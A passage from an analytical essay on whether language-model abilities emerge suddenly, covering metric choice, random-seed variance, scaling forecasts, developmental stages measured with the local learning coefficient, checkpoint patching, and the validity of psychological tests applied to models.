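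Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they analysed published BIG-bench results. Claimed emergent abilities appeared under only four of 39 metrics. Two of the four, exact match with the target answer and all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions, accounted for more than 92% of the claims. Zhao and colleagues later misread this result as showing that 8% of the jumps remain under smooth metrics. The other 8% appeared under the remaining two metrics, which need not be smooth either. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses each metric. If nearly every task had all-or-nothing marking, nearly every emergent ability would appear under it.

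"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models. It replaced all-or-nothing marking with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. With this score, the sudden jumps in performance as models got larger disappeared.

Their last test reversed the method and created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with error below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly for some cutoffs. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they scored only by getting a whole set right.

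These results show that a metric can produce a jump and probably produced several famous ones, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper says explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

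The strict metric is still valid under the mirage argument. An accountant has no use for a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so a model that goes from 3% to 35% fully correct answers has become more useful. But the argument shows that we can't infer a sudden change inside the model from that jump. It also makes the jump less mysterious, since anyone who had measured p in the smaller models could have predicted it.

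### Tests that stay at chance

On some tests, scores seem to start improving only at a certain point, even when marking isn't all-or-nothing. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so two models with the same loss had about the same score, even if one was much larger and the other had trained for longer.

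Scores on eight benchmarks rose from the beginning. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam, and a set of math word problems in English and in Chinese. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability the models gave to the correct answer and found the same turning point.

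The Brier score gave a less clear result because it also improved before the turning point. But it can improve without a model getting any better at identifying the correct answer. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though it has no more information about the answer. This is a problem for the LaMDA result too, since a smooth Brier curve may partly show that larger models are less overconfident.

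Du and colleagues found an onset but not a breakthrough, because scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, so nobody can use it to tell when exam skills begin to appear in another family of models.

Their results are a problem for any list that ranks properties by model size. They point out that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had more and better training data. A property described as "absent in small models" might appear in those models if they were trained for longer.

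Multiple-choice scores can also be erratic for a reason unrelated to jumps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the correct answer doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 as the model grows, while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The larger model is more likely to produce the correct answer than the smaller one, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

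Researchers measured how the choice of metric affects the correlation between performance and training computation in five families of models. On a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they expressed that probability as a share of the total for the available options, only about 40% of the questions reached that level. Even fewer did when they used accuracy, and switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, did not help. A continuous metric therefore doesn't guarantee that performance will be predictable from training computation.

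### Hundreds of runs of the same recipe

Both sides of this dispute mostly plotted curves using one trained model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained 250 small networks of each size for a counting task and 200 for an addition task, and networks of the same size differed only in their random seeds. In the counting task, a network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test used sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. To make addition learnable, the researchers marked each digit's position and had the network write the answer backwards.

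At many sizes the results were bimodal. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer problems and others had not, with few in between. On the counting task, one seed gave a curve with a sharp jump and another gave nearly a straight line, with the same data and settings. Even with the same seed at every size, a small network's starting parameters have no meaningful relation to a large one's, so each point on a curve is a separate random draw.

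To see how this affects a curve, suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises smoothly across five model sizes.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| Average score over many runs | 9% | 22% | 43% | 65% | 86% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5 or 90. About two times in three, the curve will show failures followed by successes, which looks like a breakthrough. The jump will most often come at the fourth size, but it may come at the second, third or fifth. Most of the remaining curves will go up and down, as if larger models sometimes lost the ability.

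Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition networks, where the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. On this view, the jump is real for each network, which either has the method or lacks it, but it doesn't mark the size at which the method becomes learnable.

Zhao and colleagues did find real thresholds, at much smaller sizes. No addition network succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head (a component that selects which earlier tokens to use) per layer. Above those limits, some networks suddenly succeeded, though most still failed. In the counting task, single-layer networks of any width were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on and always failed on longer ones. Zhao and colleagues call such a limit the minimum capacity. An ordinary curve of performance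 against size would usually put it too high, because a single run just above the limit will probably fail.

They also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two clusters. They took the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous measure, and averaged it over the test. The addition networks still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out, so the clusters were less clearly separated. This is good evidence that continuous metrics don't smooth out every jump, at least for these tasks.

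The chance of success does not always increase with size. As the counting networks became wider, their average score first fell and then rose again. The average fell because a smaller proportion of networks succeeded, even though those that did succeed kept getting better. From the averages alone, medium-sized networks would simply seem to count worse than small ones.

### Retrained language models and a grammar test

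Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in each model's final attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained the model on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. They repeated this with up to 80 different seeds for each mixture.

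When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce a valid answer choice. When the share was 10%, some scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or above. When it was above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model already did so in every run at a 10% share.

The split also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU questions. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from a distribution with a single peak, gave strong evidence against a single peak for the 10% mixture (p < 0.001). Clusters were sometimes visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The models' training loss had one smooth peak, so the split wasn't just general noise in training.

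The successful models acquired only a modest ability, though, and many were just guessing in the right format. The experiment is therefore mainly about learning to answer a multiple-choice question at all. Learning this may be part of what happens when ordinary models start to score on MMLU, but the experiment provides little evidence about when they acquire the knowledge that the exam is meant to test.

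In a third experiment, on English grammar, the researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setup. The training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main auxiliary. The test used sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the simpler rule, which moves the first, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

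With three layers, the models scored around 70% and didn't apply either rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models behaved more consistently, but different models applied different rules. Someone who tested a single six-layer model might conclude either that models of this size learn English syntax or that they don't, depending on the model.

### How well small models stand in for large ones

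Zhao and colleagues trained tiny networks on narrow tasks where failure is easy to recognise. Their Qwen models each began from one of the same two finished models, with all but the last layers intact, so they are not fully independent runs. Random damage followed by brief retraining may also split models in a way that ordinary pre-training does not. The experiments show that luck can produce a breakthrough curve, but not whether it produced the published ones.

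One later study removes part of this worry. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia models pre-trained in the normal way, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some seeds never learned to do this at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million. However, even the largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, and each test consisted of a single prompt.

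Other evidence suggests that most abilities don't depend so much on luck. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), researchers trained language models with three seeds in each of 96 configurations and tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02, and in 90% of cases it was no more than 0.16. However, three seeds can easily miss a rare failure. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

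Loss varies less between seeds than test results do. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), five models with 50 million parameters and different seeds had almost identical losses on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 on web pages. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was 0.17. A developer who watches only the loss could therefore wrongly conclude that the seed doesn't affect a particular ability.

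Small models may also exaggerate the role of chance. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. If this trend continues at greater sizes, the biggest models will vary less between seeds than experiments with small ones suggest. But the biggest models are also the ones in which people report new, difficult abilities, and chance may still affect whether a model learns an ability that is barely within its reach. Nobody has trained enough of the biggest models to test how much their results vary.

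### Forecasting scores from scale or loss

Even a steep curve doesn't meet Wei and colleagues' definition if someone could have forecast it from smaller models, and researchers disagree about how often such forecasts succeed.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and tested whether scores followed a simple function of loss. The scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, went up and down, were too noisy, had no trend, or showed a breakthrough. So breakthroughs are only one of several reasons forecasts fail.

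The outcome also depended on the setup. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, scores varied irregularly in one research group's results and rose steadily in another's. The groups had used different architectures and different numbers of answer options. If such details can determine whether a curve is regular, they can also move the point at which a property seems to appear.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they report 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter and found that, for a given benchmark, accuracy Q followed the amount of training computation C according to

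−log Q = A / C^a,

where A and a are positive numbers fitted to that benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first adjusted Q so that guessing counts as zero.

This is the same curve as in the mirage argument, with computation in place of parameters. In that argument, accuracy was exp(−k(N/c)^α), so its negative logarithm also shrinks as a power of scale. Accuracy starts nearly flat, rises steeply and levels off, but two numbers are enough to specify the whole curve. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula on smaller training runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems.

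However, they fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once it has visibly started, but they did not test whether anyone could have predicted the start from models that showed no sign of the ability. Finer measurement might help with such predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which measures a model's chance of solving each problem finely enough to extrapolate from small models that hardly ever succeed.

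Forecasts based on loss work best when the training data stay the same, as they did for Du and colleagues. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared openly available models from different developers and found that models with the same loss could have different benchmark scores. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss but different strengths.

Small models may also fail because nobody found the right hyperparameters for them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, using many randomly chosen combinations of hyperparameters. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, the loss seemed to follow no scaling law. With 64 a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close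 to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

They studied loss rather than abilities, but the same problem could make an ability falsely appear emergent. If a researcher tries only a few settings at each size, the small models will tend to fall further short of their potential than the large ones. An ability could then seem to require a large model when a small one only needed more careful tuning. Training data can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Charlie Snell and others in which some abilities appeared at smaller sizes once the researchers trained the models specifically on the task.

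### Onset with one run per size

If the test is sound, one successful run shows that a model of that size, trained in that way, can acquire the property. A failed run shows very little. In the invented example above, 45% of runs succeed at the third size, so a single run will fail more often than not. Even ten failures are not conclusive, because if a quarter of runs succeed, ten in a row will still fail about 6% of the time.

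When results vary between runs, "the size at which the property appears" could mean at least two things: the smallest size at which any run succeeds, or the smallest at which most do. In the example, these are the first and fourth sizes. A developer who wants a reliable product cares about the fourth, but a safety reviewer worried about a dangerous ability should care about the first, which a curve with a single run per size is most likely to miss.

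The effect on claims about order is worse. Suppose two properties both have the success rates in the example, and chance affects each independently. Neither property really comes before the other. But if a researcher trains one model at each size and records where each property first appears, the two will appear at different sizes about three times in four, and at least two sizes apart in nearly a third of all cases. The researcher could publish this as an order, though either property was equally likely to appear first. To reveal the mistake, the researcher would have to train more models at each size, because the variation comes from training and a longer test would not expose it.

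## Evidence from following models through training

Comparing models of different sizes can't show how any one system changed, because a small model never grows into a large one. Testing a series of checkpoints can, because each checkpoint comes from the one before it by further training. This is like testing the same child every month. Unlike a psychologist studying a child, researchers can also return to any saved point, test the model without teaching it anything, change one part of it, or repeat the whole of training with a different seed.

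The loss curve is the simplest record of training, but Trott notes in *How a model got its weights* that each point on it averages over many predictions. A model could learn parts of speech first, then grammar, then word meanings, while its average loss fell smoothly. To find stages, researchers need either a more revealing measure of the whole network or tests of particular skills.

### The local learning coefficient

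In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their tiny language model had about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. At each checkpoint they estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is roughly the number of parameters that matter to the loss.

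The definition starts from a setting of the parameters where the loss is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, V shrinks too, approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, and λ is the LLC.

In a model with only two parameters, a and b, if the loss is a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε. Cutting ε to a hundredth cuts the area to a hundredth, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², b has no effect, and the disc becomes a strip with a width of 2√ε. Cutting ε to a hundredth cuts the area only to a tenth, so λ is ½. If the loss is a² + b⁴, b has only a very weak effect near the minimum, and λ is ¾. Multiplying any of these losses by 100 would make the slopes steeper without changing λ.

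Nobody can measure volumes directly in 3 million dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues instead started from each checkpoint and took many small random steps, using a procedure that favours low loss and pulls the parameters back towards the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the procedure favours low loss. If many parameters don't matter, random steps hardly raise the loss and the estimate is low. For a loss of a², and ignoring the pull, the average loss along the way is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives ½, as it should.

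Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates, but they say that explaining why is an open problem.

They treated plateaus in the LLC, where it briefly stops rising or falling, as boundaries between stages. They based this on singular learning theory, which describes which regions of parameter settings Bayesian inference favors. To a first approximation, it favors the region with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. Suppose a complex region has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but an LLC 10 higher. Inference favors the simple region until n reaches about 9,100, and the complex one after that. A plateau would be a period spent in one region between two such shifts. However, developers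 don't train models by Bayesian inference, so this is an analogy that suggests where to look for stage boundaries.

### Five intervals in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They put a boundary wherever the slope was zero. Where the curve flattened without reaching zero slope, they put one at the flattest point if the slope there was within a chosen tolerance of zero. The boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and whether the slope is measured against steps or their logarithm. Once a researcher has fixed these, a computer can draw the boundaries without further judgement.

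Only then did they look for what had changed in each interval.

| Interval | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It uses the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads attend more to the previous token; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
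| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | No significant change |

Near the end of LM1, the model's predictions came closest to those of a simple table of word pairs. In LM2, its predictions began to depend on position. Removing information about token order barely affected the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, the induction head finds the token that followed it last time, "urs", and makes that token more likely. It depends on another head in the layer below, which marks each token with the one before it, so "urs" is marked as following "D". During LM3 and LM4, the model became better at predicting the later parts of "Dursley" in a passage from *Harry Potter* after the name had appeared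 once.

The order of the last two changes follows almost by definition, because the induction head in this design works by searching for information that a previous-token head has written. The finding that the model learns word pairs first is more informative, because it is easy to imagine a model that copies repeated names before it learns which words usually go together. But the intervals are less distinct than the table suggests. During LM2, some heads began to attend to the previous token, and the heads that would later form the induction circuit started to connect with each other, before this had any effect on the model's behaviour.

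Hoogland and colleagues also trained an even smaller model to work out a numerical rule from examples in its input, and again found five intervals. The model learned to use the examples in the second interval. In the third and fourth, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so a later period in training is not necessarily more advanced.

### Whether the last interval is a stage

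LM5 takes up about two thirds of the training run, and Hoogland and colleagues report no significant change in it. Dividing the run at four boundaries produces a fifth interval whether or not anything happens after the last boundary, at step 17,000. Nobody has identified a set of properties that distinguishes LM5 in kind from LM4, so for now LM5 is only the part of training after that boundary.

A defender could reply that the LLC is useful because it can detect a change before anyone understands it. Researchers do miss things. For example, in *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same model and found a previously unnoticed structure that deals with spaces and line breaks. But this structure began to separate from the rest during LM2 and LM3, so it adds to the account of those intervals and doesn't explain LM5. If researchers can always say that an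 interval with no known change contains an undiscovered one, no such interval can count against the method.

The interpreted intervals also need a control. Many things change in any long stretch of training, so a researcher who tries enough measures will probably find a change in every interval. A fair test would place four boundaries at random points and see whether researchers who don't know which boundaries are real find equally clear changes.

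Repeat runs give the first four intervals more support. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds, but LM5 split into further intervals in three of them. They draw no conclusion from these splits because their estimates are noisy late in training. The exact boundaries are uncertain even for one run, since Wang and colleagues place the ends of both LM3 and LM4 later by 500 steps. The number of stages found also depends on the measure used. In the number-rule model, measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries found with the LLC.

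### When a single skill appears

Baherwani and colleagues instead tested particular skills in the Pythia models already described, which come in five sizes with ten seeds each. In the number-copying test, the prompt contained a sequence ending in 9, then the same sequence without the 9, and the model had to supply the missing 9. In the other tests, the model had to complete a word that had already appeared, continue a numbered list, or choose the right name in a sentence about Mary and John.

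They defined the point of emergence as the first training step at which the model's most likely next token is the correct one. To find it, they used binary search on the 154 checkpoints, testing the middle one, then the middle one of whichever half had to contain the change, and so on. This works only if a model never loses a skill after gaining it, which they say they confirmed. They estimated the point of emergence as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

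The models that learned to copy numbers did so at very different points in training, even when they were the same size. Larger models learned earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump.

However, when Baherwani and colleagues tried several number-copying prompts on the same model, it began to answer them correctly at different training steps. Even this simple skill therefore has no single point of emergence in that model. It might be better to describe the skill as a growing set of prompts that the model can handle. Overall performance could then rise gradually even though performance on each prompt jumps.

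### Moving an attention pattern to an earlier checkpoint

Thousands of things change between two checkpoints, so a change that coincides with a new skill may be unrelated to it. Trott and a colleague tested for a causal link in a study of how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two attention heads in one layer began to attend to the first word, which indicates the meaning, at about the same time as the model began to distinguish the meanings. Disabling such heads reduced performance more than disabling random ones. Disabling them early in training had no effect, because the skill had not yet developed.

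Baherwani and colleagues did the reverse and added something to a model that didn't yet have the skill.

1. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it.
2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is how much weight each token gives to every earlier token.
3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but forced one head to use its later pattern. They repeated this for every head and noted how much the probability of the right answer changed.
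4. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effects, leaving out those that had only shifted their attention towards the first token, and transferred several patterns at once.

With enough heads patched, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. The weights and the prompt were the same with and without the patch, so the change in attention patterns must have caused the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right information, but its heads attended to the wrong places.

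The patch brings the skill forward by only one checkpoint, which is at most 1,000 training steps. The four tasks also depend heavily on finding the right token in the prompt, so an attention pattern that points to that token supplies much of the answer. Attention might matter less for a skill that requires several steps of calculation. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on a prompt and then showed their combined effect on that same prompt, so some of the heads may matter only there. This worry is reduced by a comparison of number-copying prompts in 410-million-parameter models, where pairs of prompts shared an average of about six of their top 16 heads, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance.

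Patching can also test claims about prerequisites. If a list includes property A as a prerequisite for property B, researchers can look for the mechanism behind B in a later checkpoint and transfer it to a checkpoint that lacks A. If B then appears without A, the claim is false.

### The order of learning across seeds

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task whose structure they knew completely. The network received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more. Each output bit depended on three of the input bits and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1s. The network had to learn which three input bits mattered for each output bit.

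The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each drop came when the network learned the rule for one output bit. With another seed, the network learned the rules in a different order and at different times, though someone who watched a single run could easily describe it as sixteen stages in a definite order. Nothing in the task favoured any particular order, because all sixteen rules were equally complex and none depended on another. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the relevant bits, the network learned the whole task almost at once and most of the apparent stages disappeared.

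Ordinary language is different because some patterns are simpler and more common than others. Trott describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and others compared language models of about 124 million parameters with n-gram models, which predict a word from how often it followed the previous few words. An n-gram model with n = 1 uses only the frequency of each word, one with n = 2 uses the word before, and so on. During training, the language models' predictions most closely resembled those of the n-gram model with n = 1 at around step 1,000, then those with n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work by Chang and Benjamin Bergen, which similarly found that models relied on word frequency before context.

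This order probably reflects how much evidence the training data contain for each pattern. The word "the" appears far more often than any particular five-word phrase, so a model can learn its frequency sooner. The same reasoning explains why Liu and colleagues found a similar order across models, while the sixteen bit rules had no fixed order. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't by itself support the claim that learning one pattern is a prerequisite for learning another.

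Training data can affect the timing too. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained some 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on ordinary text. These models tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier, but they did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only four seeds, but it suggests that a developer could change the order in which a model learns two skills by changing the data it trains on first.

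Models trained from different seeds may also agree without sharing an ability. In the fifty Pythia runs, agreement on individual test answers peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and later fell to about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early models were choosing the same wrong answers. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models' predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged, before the larger models converged late in training, as described earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues varied both the starting parameters and the composition of the training batches across the Pythia runs, so the results can't show which of the two caused the differences. Trott, by contrast, says that these runs all used the same data in the same order.

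Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights. They calculated statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights at each checkpoint, then used a statistical model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. They chose five so that they could compare model sizes, and it was close to the best fit for every size. In most runs, the states came in the same order. In the smallest models, the state changed on average at about 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 steps. The last four periods are therefore almost equal in length, as one would expect if the method were dividing a slow, steady drift into a fixed number of pieces.

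The two unusual runs with 410 million parameters were exceptions. They skipped a state that the other runs passed through and later returned to the first state, while their test scores fell sharply. The order of the states was therefore not invariant, whatever the states represent.

### A claimed phase transition in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a stronger claim about a single model design. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and report a phase transition between epochs 230 and 250. (An epoch is normally one pass through the training text.) The transition was visible in the model's generated text but not in its loss. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the number of different misspelled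 words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply.

For their main evidence, Hong and Hong divided the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. Rare, random events would give a ratio of about 1. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a reorganisation of the model.

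A much simpler process would produce the same reversal. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, regardless of the words around it. The number of correct words in a window then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. For incorrect words it is p. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Any model that gradually learned to spell would show this reversal, even if it improved by the same amount in every epoch.

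A second measure, the distance between the counts and a random (Poisson) pattern, also changes automatically as p rises, so it is not the independent confirmation that Hong and Hong take it to be. The remaining evidence shows that the model improved quickly around epoch 250, though the limits of this period are vague because the paper also places epoch 350 in the transition. Fast improvement is only one of the signs that van der Maas and Molenaar expected of a real transition. Hong and Hong could look for another by gradually reversing whatever condition produced the model's ability to spell and testing whether the model loses that ability at the same point.

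### Checkpoint spacing and logarithmic axes

Hong and Hong plotted their results against training time on a linear axis, because a logarithmic axis can make a smooth change look sudden. A logarithmic axis gives steps 100 to 1,000 as much space as steps 10,000 to 100,000. For example, if a model's score at step t is t / (t + 10,000), the score rises fastest at the start of training and gradually levels off, but on a logarithmic axis it looks nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply around step 10,000.

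| Step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

On a logarithmic axis, this curve is flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off, as if the skill had appeared at around step 1,000. On an ordinary axis, it rises fastest at the start and slows from then on, with no onset.

A linear axis can mislead in the other direction. If a skill develops gradually between steps 100 and 1,000, that period takes up less than 1% of a plot of 143,000 steps, so the skill seems to appear instantly. It is therefore safer to plot the results on both kinds of axis and report how many steps or tokens the change took.

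Only some of the boundaries between Hoogland and colleagues' intervals depend on whether the slope is taken against t or its logarithm. The slope against the logarithm of t is t times the slope against t, so both are zero at the same points, and boundaries where the smoothed curve turns appear on either axis. Where the curve slows without stopping, a boundary can move or disappear, because multiplying by t can move the flattest point or push the slope above the tolerance.

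No choice of axis can recover what happened between checkpoints. A Pythia model processes about 2 billion tokens in the 1,000 steps between later checkpoints. A probability that climbed steadily from step 40,100 to step 40,900 would look like a jump between steps 40,000 and 41,000. If two skills appeared at steps 40,200 and 40,800, Baherwani and colleagues' method would date both to step 40,500 and lose their order.

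Checkpoint spacing can also make a boundary look more precise than it is. Van der Wal and colleagues describe one learning phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and another between 10,000 and 100,000. To save computation, they measured test accuracy at steps 3,000 and 13,000 but nowhere in between, so their accuracy scores can't show what happened at step 10,000. Someone who suspects a jump can restart training from the checkpoint before it and save copies more often. A rise that is still sharp with checkpoints ten steps apart is much better evidence of a sudden change.

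### From small skills to broad stages

The period around step 1,000 in the Pythia runs is the best candidate here for a stage in Piaget's sense, because several abilities appeared together. At about this point, models of all five sizes stopped giving random answers, and probes began to detect more information about grammar, names and topics in their internal representations. Van der Wal and colleagues cite other researchers who found that induction heads, several other circuits and a preference for the normal order of adjectives also appeared around then or soon after.

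But the developers' learning rate schedule may have caused some of this. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the weights, and the developers raised it until about step 2,000 and then gradually lowered it. Van der Wal and colleagues note that how fast the representations changed roughly followed this schedule. They also found similar phases in research on other kinds of network, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A direct test would be to vary how long the learning rate rises and see whether the abilities appear earlier or later as a result.

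A stage of this kind would also be much narrower than a stage of intelligence. Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary skills in models below 1 billion parameters. Hoogland and colleagues call their two models case studies and do not claim that other models develop in the same way. These studies also followed pre-training, whereas people usually attribute introspection or self-awareness to chatbots that have also been through post-training. To study how those properties develop, researchers would need checkpoints from both phases.

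They would also need a test that works on early checkpoints. A model that can't yet understand a question will fail any verbal test of introspection, whatever is happening inside it. Language would then appear before introspection in every run, but only because the test requires language.

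## Experiments on introspection, theory of mind and misalignment

Language models learn from human writing about thoughts, feelings and other people's motives, so they can talk fluently about these things whether or not they have the abilities they describe. Evidence that introspection has appeared in a model therefore has to show that the model's answers depend on what is happening inside it, and not just on what people usually write.

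### Five kinds of evidence for a test

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) reviews psychological research on language models, applying the five sources of validity evidence that psychologists use for human tests.

| Source of evidence | Question about the test | How a test of a language model can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole construct? | A study of moral reasoning uses only dilemmas about runaway trolleys |
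| Response process | Does the model reach its answers in the way the interpretation assumes? | The model has seen the questionnaire in its training data and repeats familiar answers |
| Internal structure | Do the items group together as the theory predicts? | A questionnaire about five personality traits yields three groups of items, or seven |
| Relations to other variables | Do the scores predict what they should? | A model scores low on extraversion but writes very extraverted replies |
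| Consequences | What happens when people use the scores? | Someone uses a model's scores to describe the social groups it was told to imitate |

A test with unstable scores can't do well on these checks. Its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 even with a perfect measure of the same thing. Lin describes a study in which many of the moral preferences of GPT models reversed when the experimenters changed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Stable scores can be meaningless too, as when a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time.

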